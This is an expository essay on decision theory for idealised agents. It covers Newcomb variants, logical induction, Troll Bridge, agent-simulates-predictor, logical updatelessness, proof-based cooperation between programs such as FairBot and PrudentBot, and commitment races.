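Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is a long and complicated program:

```
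world():
    box_B = 0 if predict() is 2, otherwise 1000000
    return box_B, plus 1000 if agent() is 2
```

The agent has the code of `predict()`, but within its limit on proof length it can't prove what `predict()` returns or whether it matches `agent()`. The agent does know that the predictor has been right about 99 of the last 100 programs like the agent.

A UDT agent's mathematical intuition module can use this record to assign a probability of 0.99 that the prediction matches the agent's output, whichever output the agent considers. One-boxing then has an expected value of $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, so the agent takes one box.

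An ADT agent can prove much less:

| Supposition | What the agent can prove |
|---|---|
| `agent()` = 1 | `world()` returns 0 or 1,000,000 |
| `agent()` = 2 | `world()` returns 1,000 or 1,001,000 |

Slepnev's algorithm needs an exact utility for at least one action and finds none, so the agent has to act at random or take a default action. Nesov's more general arguments don't help, because the two ranges overlap. The agent could reason by cases, since it can prove that two-boxing pays 1,000 more whether `predict()` returns 1 or 2. But that is the causal argument for taking both boxes, and it doesn't account for the likely match between the programs.

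Suppose the agent can prove that the predictor runs `agent()`, but a random fault reverses one prediction in 100. ADT can handle this if the programmer describes 100 equally weighted worlds, 99 with a correct prediction and one with a reversed prediction, and defines the agent's utility as the average across them. The agent can then prove that its utility is 990,000 if it one-boxes and 11,000 if it two-boxes. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, list random environments among the weak points of proof-based decision theory, but they mean an agent that looks for a proof of one particular outcome.

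Both versions have a 1% chance of error, but from different sources. A random fault can vary from one game to the next, whereas `predict()` is a fixed program, so if it is wrong about `agent()` once, it will be wrong every time. Its answer is the same in every world where mathematics holds, so averaging over those worlds can't represent the agent's doubt. The average would also have to include worlds where a program returns something other than what it actually returns, and proof provides no weights for such worlds.

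### Conditioning on an action the agent won't take

UDT's advantage here depends on P_Y, Dai's probability distribution over what happens "supposing that S returns Y". The simplest interpretation is ordinary conditional probability:

P_Y(E) = P(E and S returns Y) / P(S returns Y)

If the agent is certain that S won't return Y, this means dividing by zero. If it is almost certain, the formula gives an answer, but not necessarily a sensible one. Suppose an agent choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill thinks there is only a one-in-a-million chance that it will take the $10, and divides that chance as follows:

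| Possibility | Probability |
|---|---|
| It takes the $10 bill and gets $10 | 1 in 10 million |
| It takes the $10 bill and gets nothing | 9 in 10 million |

The agent expects 0.1 × $10 = $1 conditional on taking the $10 bill, so it takes the $5. A misjudgement of less than one in a million has reversed its decision. It won't discover the mistake, because it never takes the $10.

Spurious proofs can mislead an agent in much the same way as conditional probabilities for very unlikely events. A proof-based agent can derive anything from a supposition it can refute, and an agent that uses conditional probabilities can believe almost anything about what follows from an event to which it assigns negligible probability. In both cases, the false belief keeps the agent from taking the action that would show the belief to be false.

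The two methods also fail at giving advice to other programs. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a program that always picks Low from the options High, Med and Low, which are worth 3, 2 and 1. PA proves that this program doesn't pick Med, so it also proves that picking Med would lead to 3. A proof-based adviser that checks Med before High will recommend Med. An adviser that knows the program's code and uses conditional probability has to divide by zero.

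A chicken rule for probabilities prevents division by zero in the agent's own decisions by making the agent immediately take any action it gives a probability of zero. The rule doesn't help with probabilities that are tiny but positive, so a stricter version makes the agent take any action whose probability is below some threshold. Alternatively, the agent can *explore* by occasionally taking each action at random, which gives it some real experience of every action.

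If P_Y is not conditional probability, it needs another definition. Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic fail when we suppose that a deterministic program returns something other than its actual output, and how that failure affects other programs. They aren't sure that a satisfactory general answer exists.

### A prior over logical worlds

In 2012, Benja Fallenstein proposed a concrete replacement for Dai's module. A "logical world" is any way of labelling every sentence of PA, up to some enormous length, as true or false. The agent generates a huge but finite number of theorems, discards every world they contradict, and gives equal weight to the rest. The probability of a sentence is the share of remaining worlds in which it is true.

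For example, suppose there are only two sentences, A and B, and the only relevant theorem is "A implies B". Of the four possible worlds, the theorem rules out the one where A is true and B is false. A is true in one of the remaining three worlds and B is true in two, so A has probability 1/3 and B has probability 2/3.

Fallenstein's agent uses these probabilities to compare whole policies. If it gives some policy a probability of zero, it follows that policy at once. Otherwise, it conditions on each policy and follows the one with the highest expected utility. As with the chicken rule for proofs, the first case never occurs if PA is sound.

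This makes all the conditional probabilities well defined, but not necessarily reasonable. Fallenstein chose equal weights for lack of a better idea, mainly to have a definite example to prove things about. One reader complained that the proposal hid the hard part of reconciling the probabilities an agent gets from short proofs with the certainties it would get from longer ones. The construction also doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn properly from evidence such as the predictor's record.

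Abram Demski's prior from the same year also had trouble with learning. It builds a theory by adding randomly chosen sentences that are consistent with those already in it. The sentence "there is a counterexample" remains consistent with all the examples of a general law that the agent has seen, so the agent never becomes nearly certain of the law, however many examples it sees.

### Logical induction

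In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues solved much of the learning problem with an imaginary stock market. Each sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price on a given day is the reasoner's probability for that sentence. Meanwhile, a theorem prover gradually proves more sentences. By day *n*, for example, it might have found every theorem with a proof of at most *n* characters.

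Each trader is a computer program that takes the prices so far and outputs what to buy and sell that day. Its running time may grow only polynomially with the number of days, which is the usual definition of an efficient program. A trader *exploits* the market if, across all the assignments of truth values that the theorem prover has not yet ruled out, its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. A *logical inductor* is a market that no efficient trader can exploit.

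Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents. A trader can buy one share every day and make 50 cents on each once the theorem prover has proved the sentence. The trader can do this forever, so the market isn't a logical inductor.

A trader can profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose PA proves that at least one of two sentences holds, but can't prove either one individually. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true. If the shares cost 20 and 30 cents, the trader can buy ten of each for $5. At least one set of ten will be worth $10, so the trader gains at least $5.

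A market like this could easily have no stable prices, because prices and trades depend on each other. Consider the sentence "the price of this sentence is below 50 cents today". If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and everyone should buy. If the price is 50 cents or more, the sentence is false and everyone should sell. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between, which guarantees that stable prices exist. They use this to construct a logical inductor that a computer could run in principle.

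The rule against exploitation ensures that the price of each sentence eventually settles and that the final prices obey the laws of probability. It also makes prices reflect patterns before the theorem prover can confirm them. If an efficient program can generate a series of theorems, their prices approach $1 as they are generated, even if the proofs take far longer to find. If the truth of a series of sentences looks random to every efficient method, their prices approach the frequency with which they are true. For example, the price of "the *n*th digit of π is a 7" approaches 10 cents if those digits are hard to predict.

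This could justify the 0.99 in Newcomb's problem. If a predictor is right about 99% of a long series of programs, and no efficient method can tell which ones it will get wrong, the market's probability that the next prediction is correct will settle near 0.99. But the agent also needs to know how likely the prediction would be to be correct if it took the action it is *not* going to take, and the guarantee doesn't cover that.

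Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this gap with Fermat's last theorem. In 1993, a mathematician could have said that if the theorem were false, there would be non-modular elliptic curves. Once the theorem was proved, mathematicians could also prove "if it were false, then 1 = 2", but the earlier answer still seems better. A logical inductor might give reasonable answers to such questions before a proof appears, since its beliefs must still allow for both possibilities. Garrabrant and colleagues could not guarantee this, and they mention decision-making as a reason to care.

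The method is also extremely slow and cannot focus on the questions that matter for a decision. No program can calculate how long the method will take to learn a given pattern.

### Bets that nobody has to settle

Garrabrant showed how a market can mislead an agent in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*. The agent repeatedly chooses between $5 and $10, using a logical inductor to estimate what it would get from each choice. One trader starts with most of the money in the market. It bets heavily that the agent will get $5 if it takes the $5 bill and much less if it takes the $10 bill. These bets are conditional, so each is cancelled if the agent takes the other bill.

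The trader's bets make the $10 bill look worse, so the agent takes the $5. The trader's bet about the $5 bill was accurate, and its bet about the $10 bill is cancelled. Markets normally correct false beliefs because traders who hold them lose money, but this trader loses nothing and can make the same bets in the next round.

The trick may not work when the agent can easily prove what the bills are worth. A reply to Garrabrant's post points out that an inductor gets this example right if it immediately gives a probability of 1 to everything proved so far. *Passing Troll Bridge* (2018) describes a loophole in the standard construction that has a similar effect. Once the theorem prover has shown that taking the $10 bill leads to $10, a small trader can bet on this without risk, so it can bet enough to overwhelm the rich trader. The problem remains when no proof is available, which is when an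 agent most needs probabilities.

An agent that occasionally explores will sometimes take the $10, so the rich trader will lose some of its bets. Garrabrant shows that such an agent learns to take the $10 except when exploration makes it do otherwise. But a random action can be disastrous, and, as in the security-guard example, the agent learns only what happens when it acts unpredictably.

Garrabrant demonstrates the second problem with a version of Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent takes either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and also gets $100 times the probability that a predictor assigns to its taking the $5. The predictor has the same beliefs as the agent, so it can't foresee when the agent will explore. Whenever the agent explores, the prediction is the same whichever bill it takes, so the $10 bill pays $5 more. The agent learns to take the $10 almost every time and gets little more than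 $10 per round. If it took the $5 almost every time, it would get about $105.

Garrabrant's other obstacle concerns updating. Suppose the agent knows whether a hidden bit is 0 or 1, but the predictor considers both equally likely. The agent again chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. If the bit is 1, it gets an extra $100 if the predictor expects that it would have taken the $5 had the bit been 0. The best policy is to take the $5 when the bit is 0 and the $10 when it is 1, which earns an average of 0.5 × $5 + 0.5 × $110 = $57.50. An agent that learns from its results always takes the $10 and earns $10, because taking the $5 earns less when the bit is 0, and its choice doesn't affect the prediction when the bit is 1.

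This is a version of counterfactual mugging. A UDT agent would handle it by choosing a policy using the beliefs it had before it learned the bit. A logical inductor doesn't form its beliefs by conditioning a prior on observations, so it has no suitable prior to go back to. It can supply probabilities for mathematical statements, but combining it with updatelessness is a separate problem.

### Asymptotic decision theory

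Another approach replaces conditioning with substitution. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* describes a theory that does this using a logical inductor. That theory is also abbreviated ADT, but it is different from ambient decision theory.

The agent starts with a finite list of strategies, such as "always take one box", and a finite list of "embedders", which are functions that take a strategy and return the utility it would earn. Each embedder represents a hypothesis about where in the world the agent's strategy matters. In Newcomb's problem, one embedder might insert the strategy into both the prediction and the final choice, while another inserts it only into the final choice.

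In each round, the agent goes through these steps:

1. It inserts itself into each embedder and compares the expected result with what it expects to earn in reality. It rejects the embedders that don't match.
2. For each remaining embedder, it estimates how much the best strategy on its list would earn.
3. It picks the embedder that promises the most and follows the best strategy for it.

If the agent earns less than the embedder estimated, that embedder becomes less likely to pass the first step next time. The agent doesn't need to explore, because it can find out what an embedder returns for "always take one box" without taking one box. This also helps when the agent has enough computing power to work out the predictor's prediction for itself. In that case, an agent that explores will learn to take both boxes, but an agent using asymptotic decision theory will take one if it learns to use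 the right embedder.

The theory relies on someone supplying a list that contains the right embedder, much as TDT relies on someone drawing the right graph. An infinite list doesn't solve this. Suppose a button always gives the agent an electric shock. For every number *n*, the list could include an embedder in which the button gives *n* shocks and then rewards the agent forever. However many shocks the agent has had, there is still an embedder in which the next press brings the first reward, so an optimistic agent presses the button forever.

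The theory also considers each choice separately and refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging. The original proof that it does at least as well as every strategy on its list contains an error. Suppose two players independently choose between two moves with the same probabilities, and the agent gets 1 if the moves match. Always choosing the first move earns 1, and so does always choosing the second. The original version of the theory divides its choices evenly between equally good strategies, so the moves match only half the time and it earns 0.5 on average. The revised write-up proposes a narrower guarantee, but leaves it as a conjecture after several failed attempts to prove or disprove it.

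Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer also study agents that face decision problems repeatedly and can't work out every mathematical fact in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023). They point out that assuming such agents know all the relevant mathematics can lead to contradictions when the environment contains descriptions of the agents themselves. Learning from repeated choices is a natural way to avoid that assumption, but Dai's algorithm was also meant for decisions an agent makes only once.

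### Troll Bridge for an agent that uses proofs

The Troll Bridge problem, which Demski made widely known, tests both methods on the same decision. Most of the results about it come from Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge, which is worth 10, or stay where it is, which is worth 0. A troll under the bridge will blow it up if the agent crosses for a "dumb reason", in which case the agent gets −10. In the first version, the only dumb reason is that the agent's proof system is inconsistent:

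```
world():
    if agent() is "stay", return 0
    if agent() is "cross", return -10 if PA is inconsistent, otherwise 10
```

The agent is modal UDT, which looks for proofs of the best outcome first and already avoids the spurious proofs in the choice between two bills. Here it crosses only if PA proves that crossing leads to 10. Let P be the statement "crossing leads to −10", and suppose P is provable. The argument then goes as follows:

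1. If the agent crosses anyway, PA must also have proved that crossing leads to 10.
2. PA has then proved two different results for crossing, so it proves that the agent doesn't cross.
3. PA can also check the proof that made the agent cross, so it proves that the agent does cross. PA is therefore inconsistent.
4. The troll blows up the bridge, so crossing leads to −10, as P states.

This argument can be carried out in PA, so PA proves "if P is provable, then P". By Löb's theorem, PA proves P, and the agent stays where it is.

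The agent's decision not to cross is understandable, because it can't prove that PA is consistent and therefore can't prove that the bridge is safe. But its reason is strange, because it should be unsure what would happen if it crossed, and instead it has proved that the bridge would blow up.

One reader defended this reasoning by arguing that if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is safe, which amounts to proving its own consistency, and only an inconsistent system can do that. An observer who knew the agent's code and saw it cross would be right to conclude that PA is inconsistent. But the agent uses that conclusion to choose an action, as though crossing could make PA inconsistent. An EDT agent makes the same kind of mistake when it refuses the gum in the chewing-gum problem.

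### Troll Bridge for an agent that uses probabilities

Probability removes some of the difficulties that Löb's theorem causes. The theorem prevents agents who require proof from trusting their future selves, but Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that it doesn't prevent agents who reason probabilistically in the same way. One might therefore expect a probabilistic agent to cross the bridge. If it is 99% confident that the bridge is safe, crossing should be worth 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−10) = 9.8.

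Suppose the agent conditions on each action and chooses the one with the higher expected utility, staying if the expected utilities are equal. It assigns probability 1 to everything it can prove and 0 to everything it can refute. It also follows the chicken rule, so it crosses if it assigns probability 0 to crossing. In this version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of that rule.

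Let P again be "crossing leads to −10". If P is provable, the agent expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying. It would then cross only because of the chicken rule, in which case the troll would blow up the bridge and P would be true. The agent can carry out this argument in its own logic, so by Löb's theorem it proves P. It is then certain that crossing would blow up the bridge, so it stays.

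Neither the agent's confidence in its own logic nor the size of the loss affects this result. If the agent lost only 0.000001 in the explosion instead of 10, it would still refuse to cross, because it assigns zero probability to gaining the 10 for crossing safely. It refuses because it conditions on crossing, which it would do only if something had gone wrong, and this turns a small risk into a certainty. Its refusal doesn't come from being too cautious about a small risk.

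The agent needs only to find and accept this one proof, not to know every theorem. A logical inductor that explores might cross safely many times, earning 10 each time, and then stop after finding the proof. In that version, the troll also blows up the bridge when the agent crosses in order to explore, so exploration doesn't solve the problem.

### Could an agent cross the bridge?

The argument fails if a proof of P wouldn't stop the agent from crossing. *Passing Troll Bridge* uses this to design a market in which the agent probably crosses. In the standard construction, traders can bet unlimited amounts on a proved sentence, which forces the agent to believe it. The new version limits how many shares each trader can buy or sell. A rich enough trader can then keep the price of "crossing is safe" high even if there is a proof against it. The agent would ignore a proof of P, so P no longer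 follows from its own provability, and Löb's theorem can't prove it.

The resulting market isn't technically a logical inductor, though it keeps all the good properties that Garrabrant and colleagues proved. The argument that the agent crosses also relies on an unproved assumption about two gamblers with unequal amounts of money. The post's author calls the solution "horribly hacky". The agent does better because it pays less attention to proofs, which is awkward because accepting what has been proved is normally an improvement.

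In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski instead describes an agent that accepts every proof but keeps its beliefs about what *would* happen if it crossed separate from its probabilities conditional on crossing. Even if it proved that crossing leads to −10, it could still have a high counterfactual expectation for crossing and might cross. The argument fails there because it needs a proof of P to guarantee that the agent stays.

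On this view, counterfactual beliefs are subjective in the way probabilities are. Rational people can disagree about the probability of rain, but each person's probabilities for rain and no rain must add up to 1. Demski hopes to find similar rules for counterfactuals, such as requiring an agent's expectations about crossing to eventually match its experience of crossing in similar circumstances. The proposal allows a rational agent to cross, but it also allows the agent to start with beliefs that make it stay.

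## What happens when others predict or bargain with the agent?

In the Troll Bridge problem, an agent that finds a particular proof does worse than one that overlooks it. Similarly, an agent can do worse in Newcomb's problem when it can out-think the predictor, and in bargaining when it can work out what the other side will demand.

### Agent simulates predictor

Gary Drescher described a version of Newcomb's problem, known as "agent simulates predictor", in which extra computing power costs a UDT agent almost a million dollars. The predictor is too weak to simulate the agent, so it relies on a general understanding of UDT and of how much computing power the agent has. The agent, however, can run the predictor's whole program and see what it returns.

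Suppose the agent runs the predictor and finds that Box B is full. This mathematical fact now has probability 1 whichever action the agent considers, so taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. The same is true if the agent finds that Box B is empty, so it takes both boxes either way. The predictor can't follow the agent's calculation step by step, but it can follow this short argument. It therefore predicts two-boxing and leaves Box B empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

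The agent simulated the predictor accurately, and the predictor was right about the agent. But a trivial program that always takes one box would have received $1,000,000, because the predictor could easily predict its choice.

The same thing can happen with proofs. Suppose the agent is a form of modal UDT that looks for proofs in PA, starting with the best outcome. The predictor looks for proofs about the agent in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are strong enough to prove that PA is sound. The predictor stops at a certain proof length, and the agent has time to search much further. Then:

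1. The predictor's search is finite, so PA can trace it and prove whether Box B is full.
2. If Box B is full, PA proves that two-boxing leads to $1,001,000. The agent looks for this outcome first, so it takes both boxes.
3. If Box B is empty, the best result PA can prove is that two-boxing leads to $1,000, so the agent again takes both boxes.
4. ZFC can prove steps 1 to 3. The predictor therefore finds a proof that the agent takes both boxes, and leaves Box B empty.

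The agent does well if it and the predictor swap proof systems and the predictor has the longer search. The agent can't trace the predictor's search, but it knows that PA is sound and that PA can trace the agent's own, shorter search. It can therefore prove that the predictor will predict its choice correctly, and so that one-boxing leads to $1,000,000.

The losing agent has proved that one-boxing gets it nothing. PA can't prove ZFC consistent, so one could argue that the agent has no reason to trust a predictor that uses ZFC, but that would only justify being unsure what one-boxing gets it.

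### Why choosing a policy doesn't help

A UDT1.1 agent doesn't use its observations until it has chosen a policy, but it does use what it calculates while comparing policies. Here it calculates the prediction from the code of the world program instead of observing it. Once it knows what the predictor returns, it expects Box B to have the same contents under every policy, so the best policy is to take both boxes.

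A LessWrong reader asked why the agent couldn't choose not to simulate the predictor, since it can foresee that doing so will cost it money. Slepnev answered that the challenge was to find a general theory that handles this case automatically, and that existing versions of UDT did not specify when to "stop thinking".

One attempted repair lets the agent take its own running time into account. The agent can then look for a proof that deciding quickly to take one box leads to $1,000,000, and act on it before simulating the predictor. This works for some predictors, but it fails if the predictor's time limit is hard to describe. Suppose the predictor simulates the agent for N steps, where N is a random 40-bit number, around a trillion. Any proof about the predictor must include those 40 bits. An agent that checks every possible string in order of length needs more than N steps to reach such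 a proof, so the predictor's simulation ends before the agent finds one.

### Choosing before working things out

A more general solution is *logical updatelessness*, in which the agent chooses a policy before observing anything and before working out certain mathematical facts. A comment on *One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories* describes this as committing to a policy early in "logical time", so that even predictors with little computing power can tell what the agent will do.

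Demski developed a version of this in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). The agent runs a logical inductor for a short time and uses its rough probabilities to choose a policy. The policy is a program that takes the probabilities the inductor reaches much later and returns an action, so the agent can still use everything it later works out, but only in the way the policy specifies.

In agent simulates predictor, the early inductor hasn't yet worked out what the predictor returns, so it can still treat the prediction as depending on the policy. It selects the policy of taking one box whatever the later probabilities are. The predictor has enough time to run this early stage itself, so it finds the policy and fills Box B. If the predictor requires only 95% confidence that the agent will take one box, the agent can add almost $50 to its average winnings by taking both boxes just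 under 5% of the time.

The method also handles a version of counterfactual mugging in which Omega uses a distant digit of π instead of a coin. An agent that decides after calculating the digit knows whether it has lost and has no reason to pay. If it instead chooses its policy before it can calculate the digit, it gives each result a probability of one half and agrees to pay, as it would with a coin.

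It is hard to decide how early the agent should choose its policy. If the first stage runs too long, the inductor works out the prediction and the agent takes both boxes. If it is too short, the agent chooses its policy using nearly arbitrary beliefs. An agent that knows too little to work out a digit of π may also know too little to understand Omega's offer. The agent also can't start by carefully working out sensible beliefs, because that takes long calculations, and their results are the sort of information it was trying not to use.

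In an example from Demski's post, a programmer creates agents to plant flowers, and runs one only if its code shows that it will plant them. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never existing. Once it knows it exists, it has no reason to plant anything, so to be run at all it would have to choose its policy before working out that it exists. A reader commented that an AI that is too updateless could come under the control of entities that we don't think exist, while one that is too updateful could lose chances to cooperate.

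Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" because there is no principled way to choose the stopping point. It also fails in the Troll Bridge problem, because the first stage has to get longer as the problems get larger, and the inductor eventually finds the proof that crossing blows up the bridge.

Demski concludes more broadly that there may be no single correct account of what depends on an agent's decision. An agent can regard the prediction as depending on its choice only if it has worked out very little. If that is right, the consequences of a decision depend partly on how much the agent already knows, which is less simple than Dai's original idea that they are whatever follows logically from the agent's output.

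### Is the problem fair?

Nesov objected that the predictor in this problem might as well be a rock with "two boxes" written on it, because its prediction is stipulated in the problem and doesn't depend on what the agent decides. An agent that faces such a rock should take both boxes. Different agents would meet different rocks, but on this view those are other decision problems and give the agent no reason to choose differently in this one.

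A reply written 13 years later rejects the comparison, because the predictor reaches its answer by reasoning about the agent's design. The predictor leaves Box B empty because UDT1.1 updates on logical facts, and would have filled it for an agent that didn't. Slepnev also thought the problem fair "in a certain sense", since the predictor rewards a simple program that always takes one box and punishes one that always takes both.

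Another commenter proposed excluding such problems by letting a world program respond to an agent's strategy but not to the decision theory that produced it. This would rule out, for example, a world that pays a dollar only if the agent's source code is a prime number. Nesov disagreed with this too, because agents don't choose which world they live in, and a world can contain a copy of the agent's code disguised so well that no one can detect it.

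The prime-number example seems too extreme a comparison, because no action could earn that dollar, whereas in the agent-simulates-predictor problem, agents that predictably take one box get the money. But nobody has found a clear line between a predictor worth taking seriously and a program too weak to count as one. One LessWrong user joked about a "predictor" consisting of a single line of code, "return DEFECT", with a note saying that it defects only because it knows you will.

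### Cooperation between different programs

Programs can also predict each other without either having to be the weaker one. *Loebian cooperation, version 2* describes a game in which two players each submit a program. Each program receives the other's source code and returns "cooperate" or "defect", and the players get the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs.

A program called CliqueBot cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Two CliqueBots cooperate, and neither player could gain by submitting something else. But they defect if one has even an extra space in its code. Simulating the opponent isn't a good alternative, because two programs that simulate each other never finish.

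In 2010, Slepnev, writing as Cousin it, used proofs to get around this. He described two programs, A and B, that may use different proof systems and length limits. Each searches for a proof that A and B return the same value, then returns 1 (cooperate) if it finds one and 0 otherwise. If such a proof exists and is short enough, both programs find it and return 1, which makes the statement true. The statement is therefore true if it is provable. By Löb's theorem it is provable, so both programs cooperate.

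Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, developed this into a general theory. Their simplest program is FairBot:

```
FairBot(opponent):
    if PA proves "opponent(FairBot) is cooperate", return cooperate
    otherwise, return defect
```

As long as PA is sound, FairBot is *unexploitable*, meaning that no opponent can defect against it while it cooperates.

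The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent, since each program cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. Suppose the two have different code. Let A be "the first cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first".

1. From the code, PA proves "if A is provable, then B" and "if B is provable, then A".
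2. PA therefore proves "if A and B are both provable, then A and B are both true".
3. If the combined statement "A and B" is provable, then so is each half.
4. PA therefore proves "if 'A and B' is provable, then A and B".
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".
6. Each program finds the proof it was looking for, and both cooperate.

Two FairBots cooperate because each cooperates on finding a proof that the other will. By the same argument, two programs that defected only on finding a proof that the other would defect would both defect. The argument doesn't require the programs to share a programming language, or even a proof system. Barasz and colleagues note that FairBots can cooperate even if their axioms contradict each other, as long as both systems can prove the steps above.

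FairBot's main fault is that it cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone. CooperateBot's move doesn't depend on anyone else's, so FairBot gives up a payoff of 3 for one of 2. PrudentBot corrects this by requiring two proofs. PA must prove that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot, and PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent must prove that the opponent defects against DefectBot, which always defects. The results are:

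| Opponent | FairBot gets | PrudentBot gets |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 3 |
| DefectBot | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot needs the extra axiom to recognise FairBot as a suitable partner. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. But PA can't prove that no such proof exists, because an inconsistent system would prove everything.

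FairBot and PrudentBot are both *modal agents*. A modal agent's action depends only on what can be proved about how its opponent acts against it or against simpler programs such as DefectBot. As with modal UDT, an ordinary computer can calculate what modal agents will do, and Barasz and colleagues wrote a program for this. They also proved that a modal agent can cooperate with FairBot but not with CooperateBot only if it considers how its opponent treats a third program.

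Researchers found no satisfactory sense in which any modal agent is the best one. This is hard because no program can achieve mutual cooperation with two CliqueBots whose code differs, since each cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Reading each other's code makes cooperation possible but doesn't ensure it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* points out that mutual defection is still an equilibrium when players choose which programs to submit, because a player whose opponent submits DefectBot can't do better than defect.

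More recent work has made the results easier to check and less dependent on reading code. Levine describes an automated system that uses the proof checker Lean to write proofs that pairs of programs cooperate. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, learning agents reach mutual cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma without proving anything. Once their past moves have matched for long enough, each agent treats its own choice to cooperate as strong evidence that the other will cooperate too.

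### Dai's submission game

Somebody chose FairBot as a strategy, but a TDT or UDT agent would have to work out for itself which program to submit. In the game Dai described in a comment on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, the agent's best choice is to submit a CDT program.

Omega hosts a game with three players. Two are AIs that run TDT and can't modify themselves. One wants paperclips and the other wants staples. You design the third player, and the two TDT AIs see its source code. Omega then picks two of the three players at random for a single prisoner's dilemma, and neither knows which opponent it has. If both cooperate, each gets 5. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets nothing.

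Suppose you submit a CDT program, which always defects. Each of Omega's TDT AIs has an even chance of facing the other one or your program. If an AI cooperates, the other AI does too, so its expected payoff is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5. If it defects, everyone defects and it gets 1. Both AIs therefore cooperate, and your program gets 6 if Omega picks it. If you submit a TDT program instead, all three players cooperate and yours gets 5.

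The right choice is therefore to submit the CDT program, whichever theory you follow. Omega's AIs read the code before they move, so even a CDT agent counts their response as an effect of the submission. Dai added that a TDT agent who had to play in person would rewrite itself to defect if it could do so first. This was a problem for Yudkowsky's claim that TDT agents have no reason to change their decision theory.

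Yudkowsky replied that the game might lie outside the class of problems that TDT is meant for. In that class, the payoff depends on what the agent decides and not on the algorithm it uses to decide. Here, the other players respond to how your program's choice depends on theirs, so different algorithms face different payoffs. A CDT program can get 6 by defecting while the others cooperate. If a TDT program defected, the others would defect too, and it would get 1.

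Yudkowsky also wondered whether Omega's AIs could protect themselves by always defecting when someone submits a CDT program. You would then get 1 for submitting CDT and 5 for submitting TDT, so you would submit TDT. But if you submitted CDT anyway, defecting as threatened would reduce each AI's expected payoff from 2.5 to 1. Whether you should give in to their policy or they should give in to yours depends on who "acts first", and he called this an open problem.

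Threats also don't work on something that can't respond to them. A reader imagined a child born with a random mutation that makes him follow CDT, in a population of TDT agents who can't tell him apart from anyone else. He defects in every game and does better than his neighbours. *Decision Theory Paradox* gives a similar result for a three-player game in which the payoffs are children. A program that always defects has 8 children when it plays with two TDT agents, while three TDT agents playing together have at most 6 each.

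Yudkowsky (2016), in *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample*, responds to a proposed counterexample in which 99 agents that follow logical decision theories such as TDT play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma tournament with one agent that follows CDT. He imagines that one agent of each kind sees a $20 bill in the street. Two days earlier, Omega bombed an orphanage if the *logical* agent's algorithm outputs the decision to pick up the bill. The CDT agent can take the $20 and the logical agent can't, but only because they face different consequences for the same act.

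With Dai's payoffs, each of the 99 TDT agents can expect about 4.95 per game by cooperating and only 1 by defecting, so they are right to cooperate. This is a good reply to the charge that TDT agents choose badly, but it gives the CDT agent no reason to become more like them. Dai later worried about this, because a real improvement in decision theory ought to be one that agents with the old theory would want to adopt.

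Part of the trouble is unavoidable. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. Any sensible theory says to swerve if the other "driver" is a rock that can't turn. Two identical agents who follow such a theory can at best share the advantage, for example by tossing a coin. The rock does better against such an agent than a copy of the agent does. Dai accepted that a rock can win this way, but thought the submission game more puzzling, because CDT, unlike a rock, is a decision theory.

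### Unequal payoffs

The players so far could all agree on what cooperation meant, but that changes when their payoffs differ. Suppose each of two players can give up 1 unit of payoff to help the other. Player 1's help is worth 10 units to player 2, and player 2's help is worth 9 to player 1. If both help, player 1 gets a net 8 and player 2 gets a net 9. If neither helps, both get 0.

This is still a prisoner's dilemma, but the argument from symmetry no longer works. There are also many ways to cooperate. If player 2 always helps and player 1 helps half the time, player 1 gets an average of 8.5 and player 2 gets 4. Player 2 prefers that to nothing, and player 1 prefers it to both always helping. Programs that can read each other's code could enforce either deal, but the proofs don't determine which deal they should make.

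Slepnev's list of open problems included a simpler example, which he called the "stupid winner paradox". Two players each write down a sum of money. If the sums add up to $10 or less, each player gets what he asked for, and otherwise both get nothing. Two superintelligent players would presumably ask for $5 each. But a human who plays against a superintelligence can ask for $9, knowing that it will predict this and settle for $1.

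The human wins for the same reason the weak predictor beats the strong agent. He can't simulate his opponent, but he knows it will simulate him and then choose its best response to what he does. A logically updateless opponent might have decided beforehand to refuse anything below $5, and a human who understood this would ask for less. But the human could also have decided beforehand to ask for $9 whatever happened.

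### Races to commit

Daniel Kokotajlo called this kind of contest a commitment race in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). In the game of chicken, the first driver to throw her steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other then has to swerve. More generally, an agent that cares only about the consequences of its actions will give in to any commitment it already knows about, so each agent wants to make its own commitments before it learns about the other's.

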